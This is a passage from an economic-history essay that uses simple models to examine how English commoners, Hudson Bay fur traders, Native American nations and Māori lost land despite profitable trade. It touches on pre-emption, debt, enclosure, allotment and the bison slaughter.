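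Suppose a village has twelve workers. If $L$ of them use the common, it yields a total of $20L - L^2$, which they share equally, so each takes home $20 - L$. The others work for employers on private land. With $x$ workers there, the marginal product of labor is $16 - x$, and competition makes employers pay that wage.

With open access, workers move to the common as long as it pays better than a job. They stop when the two pay the same:

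$$20 - L = 16 - (12 - L)$$

This gives $L = 8$. Everyone earns 12, and the village produces 152, of which 96 comes from the common.

Now suppose the common gets a private owner, who hires workers at the going wage. The owner cares about how much each extra worker adds to the yield, which is $20 - 2L$, and stops hiring when this falls to the wage:

$$20 - 2L = 16 - (12 - L)$$

The owner hires about 5.3 workers, the wage falls to about 9.3, and total output rises to about 163. The table's middle column shows what happens if the village instead keeps the common but allows only seven people to use it.

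| | Open access | Stint of seven | Private owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on the common | 8 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Pay on the common | 12 | 13 | 9.3 |
| Pay elsewhere | 12 | 11 | 9.3 |
| Income of all workers | 144 | 146 | 112 |
| Income of the common's owner | 0 | 0 | 28.4 |
| Income of other employers | 8 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Total output | 152 | 158.5 | 162.7 |

Enclosure raises output but lowers wages because open access puts too many people on the common. The eighth worker takes home 12 but adds only 5 to the yield, since his arrival reduces what the other seven get from 13 each to 12. He would have added 11.5 on private land. A private owner of the common won't pay him 12 for 5 units of output, so he has to go elsewhere, and the village produces more. But employers elsewhere will take on extra people only at a lower wage, which then applies to all twelve workers, whether or not they ever used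 the common. Together, the workers lose 32 while output rises by less than 11, so three-quarters of the owners' gain comes from workers.

*Tragedy of the Commons* (Samuelson, 1993) describes how the same mechanism affects output. Rents move workers from places where they add little to places where they add more. *Free access vs private ownership* (de Meza and Gould, 1985) qualifies this for villages with several commons, where open access attracts too many workers to land of average or better quality but may attract too many or too few to poor land.

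One objection is that English commons had stints, or limits on use, and so were not open access. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization treats open access and common property as separate problems, because under open access a newcomer can ignore the income he takes from everyone else. A stint prevents this. In the example, a stint of seven achieves more than half of the gain in output and leaves workers as a group slightly better off than open access does. If the stint was already in place, privatising the common would raise output by only about 4, which fits Clark's view that there was little to gain.

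But the stint does not stop wages from falling. The five workers without a right to use the common earn 11 before it becomes private and 9.3 afterwards. This weakens Shaw-Taylor's inference that labourers without common rights lost nothing at enclosure, because their wages could have fallen. Whether they did depends on whether enclosure reduced the work available in the village. New hedges and crops also needed labour, which would have pushed wages up. Heldring and colleagues find that more people left parishes that enclosed by Act, as the model would predict. But they also find that a larger share of the workforce in those parishes went into manufacturing, where there may have been new jobs for them.

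People at the time thought that the commons affected the supply of labour. Humphries quotes J. Plymley, who wrote in a report on farming in Shropshire that the common "operates upon their minds as a sort of independence" and complained that labourers missed many days' work because of it. In economic terms, the common was part of the labourers' outside option, which let them turn down jobs they did not want. English landowners had reasons to enclose other than obtaining workers, whereas colonial governments in southern Africa later used land law deliberately for that purpose.

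### What would have compensated the workers

In the example with open access, restoring the workers' income would take 32, or about 2.7 each, but the new owner's entire rent is only 28.4. Even if the twelve workers had received equal shares in the common and collected the rent themselves, each would have ended up with 11.7 instead of 12. The missing 3.6 of the 32 would have to come from the other employers, who gain 14.2 from lower wages. Full compensation is possible, with 10.7 left over, but it requires taxing employers who had no connection to the common.

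The English system instead compensated only the owners of rights. Suppose the common has a stint of seven, and the seven owners of those rights divide the land among themselves. Each now earns a wage of 9.3 and receives 4.1 in rent, for a total of 13.4, compared with 13 before. They gain slightly unless legal costs and fences use up more than a tenth of the rent. The other five workers each lose 1.7 and cannot claim compensation from the commissioners, because they had no right to use the common.

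## The North American fur trade and the loss of Native land

Most of the labourers who lost out from English enclosure had never owned the land they used. Yudkowsky chose Native Americans as his example because they did possess their land, and many traded profitably with Europeans for generations before losing it. Around Hudson Bay in the early eighteenth century, Native hunters met both conditions of the autarky guarantee, because they controlled the country and could manage without the traders. Further south, settlers wanted the land itself, and governments obtained it by methods ranging from purchase to war.

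### Furs for kettles and cloth

The English crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670 to buy furs, mainly beaver, which European hatters made into felt. In *Agents of their Own Desires*, Carlos and Lewis (2001) use the company's accounts and letters to reconstruct the trade at York Factory, its largest post. Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa people controlled the post's hinterland of nearly a million square kilometres and did all the trapping. The English came to trade rather than settle, so nobody disputed who owned the land. The company tried to keep the peace because war interrupted the supply of furs, and neither side could coerce the other.

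The company priced everything in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver pelt. A blanket cost 7 and a gallon of brandy cost 4. In 1740, according to Carlos and Lewis's survey for EH.net, hunters spent 44% of their fur income on guns, ammunition, knives and other equipment, and 9% on household goods such as kettles and blankets. They spent another 24% on tobacco and alcohol, and 23% on other luxuries, mainly cloth. They bought less than 500 gallons of spirits that year, enough for at most ten small drinks per adult. Alcohol was a bigger problem elsewhere. In 1772, Choctaw chiefs in the south-east complained that rum was pouring in on their nation like a sea.

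Hunters who had travelled hundreds of miles to York Factory still turned down goods they disliked. English hatchets with small cracks broke in the extreme cold, so hunters refused them unless they had no choice. In 1739 the post's manager, James Isham, sent London a list of nineteen complaints, including kettles that were too heavy for their size, blankets six to nine inches too short and rings too wide for women's fingers. He also sent back the large pearl beads, which almost nobody would take.

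Prices improved for the hunters after French traders moved into the area in the 1730s. In 1730, the hunters handed over furs with a list value of 47,656 made beaver and received goods and gifts listed at 33,734, or about 71%. Once they could sell to the French instead, this figure rose to 115% by the early 1750s. Part of the increase reflected higher fur prices in Europe. The average price of a beaver pelt in Britain roughly doubled between the mid-1720s and the early 1750s, while the hunters' returns rose by just over 60%, so they captured a large part of the gain but not all of it.

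Native traders could bargain hard because they did not need the company to survive. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering and other traditional work took up at least 75–80% of Native labour. Europeans sold them no food, and the posts relied on Native hunters for some of their own supply. Kettles and blankets probably became necessities for the families who adopted them, but those families could still feed themselves if they refused a bad deal.

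### How well the hunters lived

In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), Carlos and Lewis conclude that Native families had real incomes close to those of low-income English families. Binnema (2012) reports in a favourable review that Native people ate much better and had somewhat better clothing but worse housing. Carlos and Lewis compared incomes by pricing each group's typical purchases both around Hudson Bay and in England. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Economics of Fur Trade*, the cost of living differed by 8% to 24%, and which group had the higher cost depended on whose purchases Carlos and Lewis used for the comparison.

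Some of the prices in the comparison are doubtful. Carlos and Lewis value a Native family's clothing at £13 and a low-wage English family's at £1.20, because they price leather by the beaver pelts it would have traded for. According to the textbook, English people probably would not have wanted to wear leather. Stephen (2012), reviewing the book for *Manitoba History*, objects that it compares unlike things using incomplete data.

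The evidence that the hunters gained from trading is stronger than the evidence that they lived as well as English workers. They chose what to buy and could refuse to trade. When fur prices rose, they brought in more furs and spent more of the proceeds on luxuries. Samuelson's proof uses the same reasoning, inferring that people gain from trade when they choose it over staying as they were.

But the trade also used up the beaver. Carlos and Lewis model the animals' yearly growth with a standard formula,

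$$F(X) = aX - bX^2$$

where $X$ is the number of beaver and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Growth is fastest when the population is half of what the land can support, so that is where hunters can take the most each year without reducing it. Simulations put the beaver near that level until the 1730s, after which their numbers fell to about half of it. By the formula, the land could then supply a quarter fewer pelts a year. York Factory received an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year in 1740–43 and 15,500 in the 1760s, although for much of this period French traders were also taking a share.

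Hunters had some property rights in beaver. Outsiders could not trap for trade on another group's territory, but they could kill beaver there for food. This exception protected families from starvation in a harsh climate, but it also meant that a hunter who spared a beaver could not count on finding it the next year. Better prices for furs made waiting even less attractive. Part of the hunters' endowment was disappearing without any theft as they traded.

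Native hunters also lost the benefit of rival buyers. The French left after 1763, and the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main remaining competitor in 1821. The company paid hunters in credit they could spend only at its own posts, and did not pay in cash until the late nineteenth century. According to the textbook, the years of competition before the merger had also been rough on Native communities, whom traders bullied and plied with alcohol. Business circumstances left hunters with a single buyer, whereas United States law allowed Native landowners only one.

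### One lawful buyer

By the end of the nineteenth century, non-Native people owned nearly all the land in the United States. Stuart Banner, a law professor, argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that most of it changed hands through the legal forms of purchase and treaty, and that earlier historians had overemphasised direct seizure. The historian Eric Foner (2006) summarises this argument in the London Review of Books, but also stresses that settlers put down resistance with "brutally effective violence".

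In another review, Carson (2006) explains that Banner distinguishes the right to govern land from the right to own it. This matters because whoever governs also decides which land sales are valid. Under a rule called pre-emption, colonial governments and later the United States barred private citizens from buying land directly from Native nations, leaving the government as the only legal buyer.

The Supreme Court endorsed the rule in 1823, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. Two land companies had bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. People claiming through those purchases sued William McIntosh, whose title came from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the chiefs had authority to sell and that their nations rightfully possessed the land, but he ruled that American courts could not recognise the sales. He reasoned that discovery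 gave exclusive title to the European nation that made it, and that Native nations kept a right to occupy their land but could no longer sell it to whomever they pleased.

The ruling lowered land prices by stopping buyers from bidding against each other, as Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). In the example of the imaginary plot, which grows 10 units of food a year, competing firms would bid the rent up towards 100. If only the government may rent the plot from the farmer, it can offer her 12 and let the plot to a firm for 90. She gains 2, the firm gains 10 and the government gains 78.

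Pre-emption takes most of the owner's gain, but she is still better off than she would be without trade, so the guarantee holds. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the rule protected Native sellers from land companies that might have defrauded them, and that the decision obliged no one to sell. This defence works only if the owner's alternative to selling stays as good as it was.

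Kades argues that it did not. Disease killed much of the Native population, and settlers depleted the wild game that people lived on. He thinks these losses did far more than war to make land cheap. Governments sped them up by using discounted land to attract settlers to the frontier, with some of it reserved for former soldiers. If newcomers hunted around the farmer's plot until it produced only 5 units a year, she would accept an offer of 6. She would be better off than if she had refused, but much worse off than before the settlers came.

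The legal scholar Felix Cohen defended the American record by arguing that the United States had paid for almost every square foot of its territory. According to an Independent Institute article, the total came to some $800 million by the twentieth century. But whether a payment was fair depends on what the sellers faced if they refused. Joseph Story, one of the judges who joined Marshall's unanimous opinion, said five years later that it violated natural law and moral right.

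### Jefferson's plan for debt

On 27 February 1803, President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, about how to get more land. He expected Native people who took up farming and weaving to need less forest and to trade some of it for supplies. To encourage this, he planned to expand the government's trading houses, which sold goods to Native customers. He added that he would be glad to see influential individuals run into debt there, because when their debts grew beyond what they could pay, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands".

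The trading houses would also sell goods at prices that only covered their costs, according to a fuller text of the letter. Private traders needed a profit and could not have matched those prices for long. So buyers would have got an excellent deal on each kettle and blanket, while the government became the main creditor of the people whose land it wanted.

One step in Samuelson's proof fails if the farmer buys on credit. She was safe partly because she spent only what she earned, so trading never put her land at risk. Suppose she buys goods worth 20 units of food on credit. She has 4 units left each year after eating, so she could repay in five years, but the lender demands everything now and accepts the plot instead. Her purchases were voluntary, but she is forced to sell, and the lender gets land that yields 10 units every year for a one-time payment of 20.

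Jefferson was counting on people who could not repay their debts, because the government would then obtain their land. An ordinary lender tries to avoid default. An economist could argue that borrowing is trade across time and that a borrower can gain from it, but that argument assumes the borrower expects to repay. The debtors were also individuals, while the land belonged to whole nations. If a plot belonged to ten families and one leader ran up the debt, nine families would lose their land to pay for goods they had never received.

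The letter is strong evidence of what Jefferson wanted, but it gives no measure of how much land changed hands in this way.

### When buying was cheaper than fighting

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) tries to explain why the United States sometimes bought Native land and sometimes fought for it, based on what each side stood to lose. According to Truth on the Market's summary of the article, settlers arrived with royal charters for land that Native nations already controlled, so each side had to decide whether to press its claim or give way. War destroys lives and property that both sides could keep by negotiating, so the price they agree on depends on what each expects to happen if they fight.

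The plot makes the logic concrete. Let $V$ be its value to the government and $H$ the farmer's harvest. The government thinks it has a chance $p$ of winning a fight that would cost it $c$. The farmer puts her own chance at $q$, and fighting would cost her $d$. The government expects to gain $pV - c$ by fighting, so it will pay up to $V$ minus that amount. The farmer will take anything above what she expects from resisting. They can agree on a price $P$ if

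$$qH - d < P < (1-p)V + c$$

Suppose the land is worth $V = 100$ to the government and $H = 10$ to the farmer, and both sides think the government has an 80% chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost the government 15 and the farmer 1. Both would then prefer any price between 1 and 35 to war. Without the threat of force, the range would have been 10 to 100. If they sign a treaty at a price of 5, they avoid war, but the farmer loses half of what she had under autarky. When the government is certain to win, the most it will pay is its cost of fighting, $c$, just as the AI firm would never pay more in rent than it would cost to seize the plot.

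Before the United States had a large standing army, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had a good reason to negotiate. With an army, soldiers were paid whether or not they fought, and the people who wanted the land no longer bore most of the risk. In the example, suppose the government's extra cost of fighting falls to zero and its chance of winning rises to 95%. It will now offer at most 5. A farmer who wrongly thinks she has a 70% chance of winning will hold out for at least 6, so they fight. Before the army, the same farmer could have settled for any price from 6 to 35.

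Anderson and McChesney also thought that negotiation was more difficult on the Great Plains. Nations there followed bison herds and found it harder to enforce claims to particular land, according to The American Conservative. A buyer could pay one nation and then have to deal with another that claimed the same area. The magazine adds that the army had officers whose careers and budgets depended on more fighting.

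The article's evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The pattern fits the model, but whether the timing fits depends on when the standing army began. Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, which would match the change. The American Conservative dates it to after the Civil War, which ended in 1865, when battles had already outnumbered treaties for two decades. Settlement had also reached the plains by then, so the counts cannot separate the effect of the army from that of unclear land claims.

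Counting every treaty as trade also hides how much force affected the price. Kades objects that raiding and trading were two ends of a range, and that the United States combined methods from both to get land as cheaply as possible. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a master's-level study of American treaties, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to examine the violence and coercion that preceded negotiations, which Anderson and McChesney had largely left aside. The number of treaties is therefore weak evidence that the sellers were willing, although it is good evidence that war was expensive.

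### The extent of the loss

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) gives the most comprehensive estimate of how much land Native nations lost. Over seven years, the research team combined tribal, settler and government records into a dataset for what is now the contiguous United States. They compared the area each tribe historically occupied with the land it has today, allowing for places that several tribes shared.

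Tribes have lost about 99% of the land in the dataset. More than 42% of them have no federally recognised land, and the rest hold about 2.6% of their former area on average, according to Labroots' *Historical land dispossession makes Native Americans more vulnerable to climate change* (2021). Governments and settlers forced people to move an average of 150 miles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond 'Trail of Tears'*.

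Historical records are incomplete, and Farrell and colleagues think the gaps probably make their estimate of the original area too low, which would mean the true loss is even larger. The total covers land lost by any means, including purchase, war and the division of reservations into individual plots after 1887, so it doesn't show how much Native nations sold willingly. But it does show that they lost most of their land despite a long history of profitable trade.

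### The end of the bison

The nations of the Great Plains also depended on bison, which no one could fence in. North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century and fewer than 100 by the late nineteenth. Hunters took more than a century to eliminate them east of the Mississippi. They then killed the 10 to 15 million left on the plains in little more than ten years, according to *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011).

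Taylor traces the speed of the bison slaughter to Europe, where an 1871 invention in London let tanners turn the hides into leather for industrial use. European buyers wanted so much of it that the price barely fell as more hides arrived. American law let anyone hunt the herds.

A simple calculation shows why that combination was so destructive. Suppose each hunter kills $kX$ animals a day when the herd has $X$ animals, sells each hide for $P$ and could earn $w$ a day doing something else. Hunters keep coming until the two kinds of work pay the same:

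$$PkX = w \quad\text{so}\quad X = \frac{w}{Pk}$$

If the price of a hide doubles, hunting remains worthwhile until the herd is half the size at which hunters would otherwise have stopped. Here the price held up despite the large supply of hides, so hunters kept shooting. In many markets, the price would have fallen and hunters would have stopped while plenty of animals remained. An owner of the whole herd would have kept enough animals to breed, but a hunter who spared one left it for the next hunter. Territorial rules gave the beaver around Hudson Bay some protection, but even there numbers fell as prices rose.

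Taylor supports the argument with trade statistics and first-person accounts. Bison hides were not recorded separately, so he estimated their number from American hide exports to Britain and France, using exports to Canada as a baseline. Macmillan's *Buffalo Hide Imports*, a textbook graphic based on an earlier version of his paper, shows almost nothing before 1871, more than a million hides in 1875 and some 3.5 million by 1878. Those 3.5 million hides account for only about a quarter to a third of the bison that had been on the plains. Hides that stayed in America and animals that hunters wasted would have to account for the rest. The timing is strong evidence that European demand set off the slaughter, but Taylor also blames American policy for failing to stop it.

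The loss of the herds helped open the land to settlers. American Heritage's *Prelude To War* (2026) describes the Buffalo War of 1874–75, in which the army defeated the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches. By the war's end, the bison were gone from the southern plains and settlers could move freely into former Native land from central Kansas to central Texas. In terms of the raid-or-trade model, destroying the herds reduced $H$, what a nation could expect to live on if it kept its land, and so made holding out less worthwhile.

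The loss of the bison harmed people's health within a generation. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2024), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, compare Native nations that had relied on bison with others that had not. Bison-reliant people had been among the tallest in the world, a sign of good nutrition in childhood, but this advantage disappeared among those born after the herds were gone. By the early 1900s, the child death rate was also 16 percentage points higher in bison-reliant nations than in the others.

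The difference in income has lasted much longer. From the second half of the twentieth century to the present, average income per person has been 28% lower in bison nations than in other Native nations, according to Feir and colleagues' 2022 working paper. The general loss of land cannot easily explain the gap, because those other nations lost land too. Differences in farm productivity, self-government or the 1887 law that divided reservations cannot easily explain it either.

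Jefferson wanted influential Native people to borrow while their nations still had land to give up. But Feir and colleagues find that after the bison disappeared, limited access to credit made it harder for Native people to move or take up other work.

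## Laws that made shared land saleable: Māori land courts and American allotment

Jefferson's plan could turn leaders' debts into land only if their nation agreed to give some up. Later in the nineteenth century, New Zealand and the United States removed this obstacle by passing laws that put communal land into the names of individuals, who could sell their share or lose it to a creditor. Before these laws, many Māori communities owned their land, traded profitably and could stop trading when they chose, so they met both conditions of the autarky guarantee.

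### Māori farming and trade

In 1840, Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori possession of their land. It also introduced pre-emption, as in the United States, so Māori could sell land only to the Crown.

Many settlers depended on Māori for basic supplies, according to Meeting Place's *Pioneering Exporters* (2014), and by the mid-1850s Māori communities were also shipping large amounts of wheat to Australia to feed gold miners. Māori owned most of the North Island's coastal ships. Between 1846 and 1860 they had 37 flour mills built in Auckland province, according to *Early diet*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. Another Te Ara entry, *Te Māori i te ohanga*, conflicts with that count, giving around 50 mills in the Waikato alone, which was only part of the province. It also reports that in 1858 Māori in the province had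 51 registered ships and 36 licensed vessels.

When the price of wheat fell sharply in early 1856, Māori growers withheld their crop from sale. Like the hunters at York Factory, they could turn down a bad price because they could feed themselves. Some of their investments failed. By 1856, Māori mills could no longer compete with steam mills in Auckland and Napier, and some tribes still owed money for mills that were now worthless. But *For a season quite the rage?*, a thesis on these businesses, argues that most of the investments were sensible at the time, and rejects the popular view that Māori bought mills and ships as status symbols.

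### The invasion of the Waikato

On 5 May 1863, New Zealand's premier, Alfred Domett, proposed to Governor George Grey that the government confiscate land from Māori "in a state of rebellion", according to Te Ara. In July, the government ordered Māori living between Auckland and the Waikato to swear allegiance to the Queen and hand over their weapons. Those who refused would forfeit their land, according to NZHistory, a government website. British troops then invaded the Waikato, the heartland of the Kīngitanga, a movement that had united many tribes under a Māori king.

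Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act in December 1863 during the war. It allowed the government to confiscate land from any tribe, or part of a tribe, that it judged to have rebelled. The government took 1,202,172 acres in the Waikato, according to NZHistory's *Legacy of war*, and later "returned" about a quarter. The Waikato tribes lost almost all their land. Māori who had stayed neutral or fought for the government lost land too.

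Trade did not prevent the war, partly because the land was worth more than the trade. Seizing the farmer's plot would bring the AI economy 10 units of food a year but end the trade that earns it 3.2, so it would gain only if the fight used up less than 6.8 units a year. The risk of losing a customer or supplier protects an owner only when the loss would be large compared with the value of the land. In New Zealand, the fall in wheat prices had probably made that loss less worrying by 1863 than it would have been ten years earlier.

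The people who benefited from trade were also not the same people who wanted the land. Aucklanders who bought Māori flour had a reason to want peace, but Grey and his ministers decided whether to go to war. By August they were recruiting military settlers by promising them a share of the land they planned to seize. The Spinoff (2021) dates the confiscation plans to before the invasion. The land therefore helped to pay for the war, and British troops did much of the fighting, so colonists did not bear the full burden. This is close to Anderson and McChesney's explanation of why the United States fought more once it had a standing army.

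Land may not have been the only motive. The government also wanted to end the Kīngitanga's rival authority, and might have fought for that even at a loss. Domett's proposal shows that confiscation was not an afterthought, but its timing doesn't show which motive led to the war. In either case, trade was too weak to restrain the government. The government's grain store for Māori sellers at Onehunga, near Auckland, stood unused from the outbreak of war until the early 1870s.

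### Ten names on a title

Māori lost much more land through sales than through confiscation. Many of the sales followed from the creation of the Native Land Court under the Native Lands Acts of 1862 and 1865. The court decided who owned Māori land under custom and replaced customary rights with legal titles. The Acts also suspended pre-emption, so private buyers could deal directly with anyone whose name was on a title.

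A single claimant could bring land before the court, even over the objections of the rest of the hapū, the kin community that held it. Other members then had to attend or risk losing their rights. The claimants also had to pay court fees and the cost of a survey.

The 1865 Act let the court award a block of land to no more than ten people. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty, reports in *He Kura Whenua ka Rokohanga* (2016) that Māori at first cooperated because they expected the ten to act as trustees for everyone else, as chiefs traditionally did. But in law, the ten were absolute owners. The court could also award large blocks to a whole tribe, but it hardly ever did.

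The sale of the Heretaunga block, about 19,000 acres of plain near Napier in Hawke's Bay, shows how a title led to debt and then to a sale. Its owners had been leasing it informally to a settler named Tanner since 1864. When they took it to court, the chief Karaitiana Takamoana wanted only his name on the title. He asked the judge whether other people could sell if they were added, and the judge said no one could sell without the consent of the rest. About a hundred people then went outside and chose ten names to represent sixteen hapū.

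The judge's answer was wrong. The lawyers who later advised on the title concluded that each of the ten owned an undivided tenth, which he could sell on his own and his creditors could seize. In late 1868, one of the ten, Te Waaka Kawatini, signed over his interests in several blocks to a trader who had been supplying him on credit. Tanner settled with the trader and bought the Heretaunga share for £1,000.

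Another chief, Tareha, owed money to two storekeepers. They followed him to Wellington with an interpreter and pressed him to sell there, away from his advisers. He agreed to sell for £1,500, all of which went to the storekeepers. "I was alone," he said afterwards. Creditors then served writs on Karaitiana and his half-brother, who owed more than £4,000. In December 1869, the two signed an agreement to sell, although Karaitiana had been determined to keep the land.

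Tanner and his partners paid about £1.33 an acre. The government had recently sold nearby land in small lots for a little over £3 an acre. A commission of inquiry investigated the sale in 1873. Its chairman, Judge C. W. Richmond, nevertheless thought the price adequate, because the block was under a 21-year lease at a low rent that had perhaps halved its value. He rejected Māori claims of fraud but strongly criticised the land court, according to Te Ara's *The Native Land Court in practice*.

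One of the commission's two Māori members, Hikairo, took a harsher view of the buyers. In *Reports by Mr. Commissioner Hikairo and Mr. Commissioner Wheoro*, he wrote that storekeepers in Hawke's Bay gave owners goods on credit, then asked for the land at a very low price. They approached each owner separately, on the road, in pubs or when he was ill in bed, and stopped only when he agreed. He said buyers in other districts called all the owners together and explained the terms. If the owners disagreed, the buyers asked for the land to be divided between those who wanted to sell and those who did not. Hawke's Bay was therefore one of the worst cases, but the same law applied in every district.

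### Why individual titles made land cheap

Suppose ten families live off the imaginary plot and each gets 1 unit of food from it. If they decide together, they will refuse any rent below 10. If the title is in one man's name, he can keep the rent and gives up only his own family's 1 unit, so the reservation price falls from 10 to 1. He gains by accepting a rent of 2, although the ten families together lose 8.

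A chief who cared about his people, or feared their anger, would hold out for more, but a creditor who could seize the chief's share did not need his agreement.

Parliament tried to fix the problem in 1867 by allowing the court to record everyone with an interest and to forbid sales until the owners had divided the land. The court did this in at least one block, where AJHR (1950), a volume of New Zealand parliamentary papers, lists ten people on the title and 137 beneficial owners. But the rule was optional, and the chief judge, Francis Fenton, was reluctant to apply it because he thought the law was meant to end communal ownership.

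A new Act in 1873 required the court to list every owner. Each owner now had a share they could sell, but the law gave the hapū no way to make binding decisions about the land. A share also didn't entitle its owner to any particular piece of ground to farm. The Tribunal concludes that individuals could do virtually nothing with their shares except sell them. Richmond compared the court's effect to cutting the band around a bundle of sticks, which a buyer could then break one at a time.

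The example shows how this works when all ten families own an equal share. Suppose they farm better together, so a share yields 1 while all ten remain, 0.9 when nine remain, and so on down to 0.1 for the last. A buyer can pay the first family slightly more than 1, the second slightly more than 0.9, and so on. In total, the buyer pays only a little over

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.1 = 5.5$$

for land the families would not have let go together for less than 10. If each family expects the others to sell, it will take anything above 0.1, and the buyer gets the whole plot for little more than 1. Every seller does better than by refusing, but the ten end up with a fraction of what they had under autarky.

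Hawke's Bay provides some evidence that acting together had worked. After fighting broke out over secret sales to the Crown in 1857, chiefs agreed to keep their remaining land, and by 1860 sales had stopped. The agreement held until the court began to issue titles. New Zealand Parliament's *Heretaunga Tamatea Claims Settlement Act* (2018) records that between 1866 and 1870 the court awarded more than 330,000 acres there to ten or fewer owners per block. By 1900 the district's tribes had lost about 1.2 million of their 1.4 million acres, mostly through Crown purchases, some of which came before the court existed. The court's titles cannot explain all of the loss, but they help explain why sales started again.

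### How much land Māori lost

In 1840, Māori owned nearly all of New Zealand. By 1865, they had lost most of the South Island and about 10 million acres of the North Island, according to the Tribunal's figures. The Crown had bought some 6.5 million of those 10 million acres under pre-emption and confiscated the other 3.5 million. Māori sold a further 10.7 million acres of the North Island between 1865 and 1909, which left them with just over 7 million.

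These figures imply that Māori still owned about 64% of the North Island in 1865 and about 25% in 1909. The share in 1900 was probably not much higher than in 1909, because the Crown stopped buying between 1899 and 1905. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*, a site for owners of Māori land, puts Māori ownership at about 8% of the whole country by 1920.

Sales in the land court era account for about half of the land Māori lost in the North Island. But the Crown had bought most of the South Island before the court existed, so a government that is the only lawful buyer can acquire a great deal of land without individual titles. From the 1870s, the Crown combined monopoly buying with individual titles. It often barred private buyers from a district, set its own price and bought owners' shares one at a time.

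Māori leaders generally preferred leasing to selling, and by 1909 they had leased out another 3 million acres. They still owned this land on paper, but the Tribunal says most of it was "effectively removed from Māori control". One reason, in the case of the Heretaunga lease, was that the owners would have had to pay for improvements the tenants had made when the lease ended, which people already in debt might not have been able to afford.

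### Allotment in the United States

Native nations in the United States also had rules that kept land within the community. Local groups could trade the right to use land with other members but could not sell to outsiders, according to ICT, a Native American news organisation. In the 1830s, some Creek and Cherokee laws forbade leaders to sell land without the national council's permission, and tribal authorities executed several prominent men for breaking them.

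The General Allotment Act of 1887, often called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations into individual plots. A household typically received 160 acres. The government then declared much of the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlers, so a nation could lose land before any of its members had sold any. The government held the individual plots in trust for 25 years, during which the owners could not freely sell them and did not pay property tax. After that, the owners were supposed to receive full title.

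The Burke Act of 1906 allowed officials to end the trust early if they considered an owner competent to manage their own affairs. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, describe full title as a reward that encouraged people to prove their competence. But officials, especially after 1917, also issued titles to people who had not applied for them, and even to some who objected.

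A full title could be a burden because it ended the trust's protection and made the plot taxable. A family that grew its own food might have no money for the tax, and after a few years the county could auction the land to recover what they owed, even if they had never borrowed against it or offered it for sale. On the imaginary plot, an owner who missed a tax of 1 unit for three years could see land that yields 10 units every year sold for the 3 she owed, if nobody at the auction bid more.

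By the usual estimate, Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were land that Native nations gave up or that the government opened as surplus, so most of the loss did not depend on an individual's right to sell. Owners of individual plots sold or lost about 27 million more after receiving full title. That was about two-thirds of the land individuals had received, so they did not keep most of it for long once they could sell it.

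The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, but it did not take back plots that had already passed into full title. As a result, reservations often had land that owners could sell next to land that they could not.

### Land that owners could not sell

The economists Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard used this patchwork to measure how a ban on selling affects land use. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, they compared satellite images of plots still in trust with those of immediate neighbours in full title. Neighbouring plots tend to have similar soil, rainfall and access to roads, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the title. Plots in full title were 13% more likely to be in productive use. The effects had lasted for up to eight decades, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison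 (2023).

A 2019 version of *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* gives two main reasons a ban might have this effect. A bank will not accept land as security for a loan if it cannot sell the land after a default. Also, trust land did not pass through the ordinary courts that settle estates, so each generation of heirs inherited it jointly. In a related paper, *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) explain that heirs share the rent but must agree almost unanimously to sell the land or change how they use it.

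Joint inheritance quickly makes it hard for owners to agree. If every owner leaves three heirs, a 160-acre plot has 27 owners after three generations and 81 after four, with about 2 acres each. Even if each owner independently has a 95% chance of approving a plan, the chance that all approve is 25% with 27 owners and less than 2% with 81. Jacob Russ and Thomas Stratmann find that reservation land has broken up into millions of such shared claims (*New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country*, Turtle Talk, 2014).

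The 13% estimate is good evidence that trust land is used less, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from the ban on selling. Officials gave full title to people they thought competent. They may have chosen better farmers or better plots, although comparing neighbours reduces the second problem. Besides the ban, the trust involved federal supervision and joint inheritance.

New Zealand's experience helps to separate the effects of the ban on sales from those of joint inheritance. Māori could sell their shares, but the land court divided each share equally among an owner's children, and some blocks now have many thousands of owners. In 1909, Māori were using only about 360,000 of their 7 million remaining acres in the North Island for villages and farming. Māori owners therefore faced much the same problems even though they were free to sell, which suggests that joint inheritance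 causes part of the damage attributed to the ban in the American comparison.

The satellite images also don't show who owns the crops. If a Native family lost its plot in a tax sale and a settler then planted wheat there, the plot would count as a success for full title. The study measures how well people use the land. To learn whether the original owners were better off with the right to sell, it would also have to follow the families who lost their plots.

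### What the right to sell is worth

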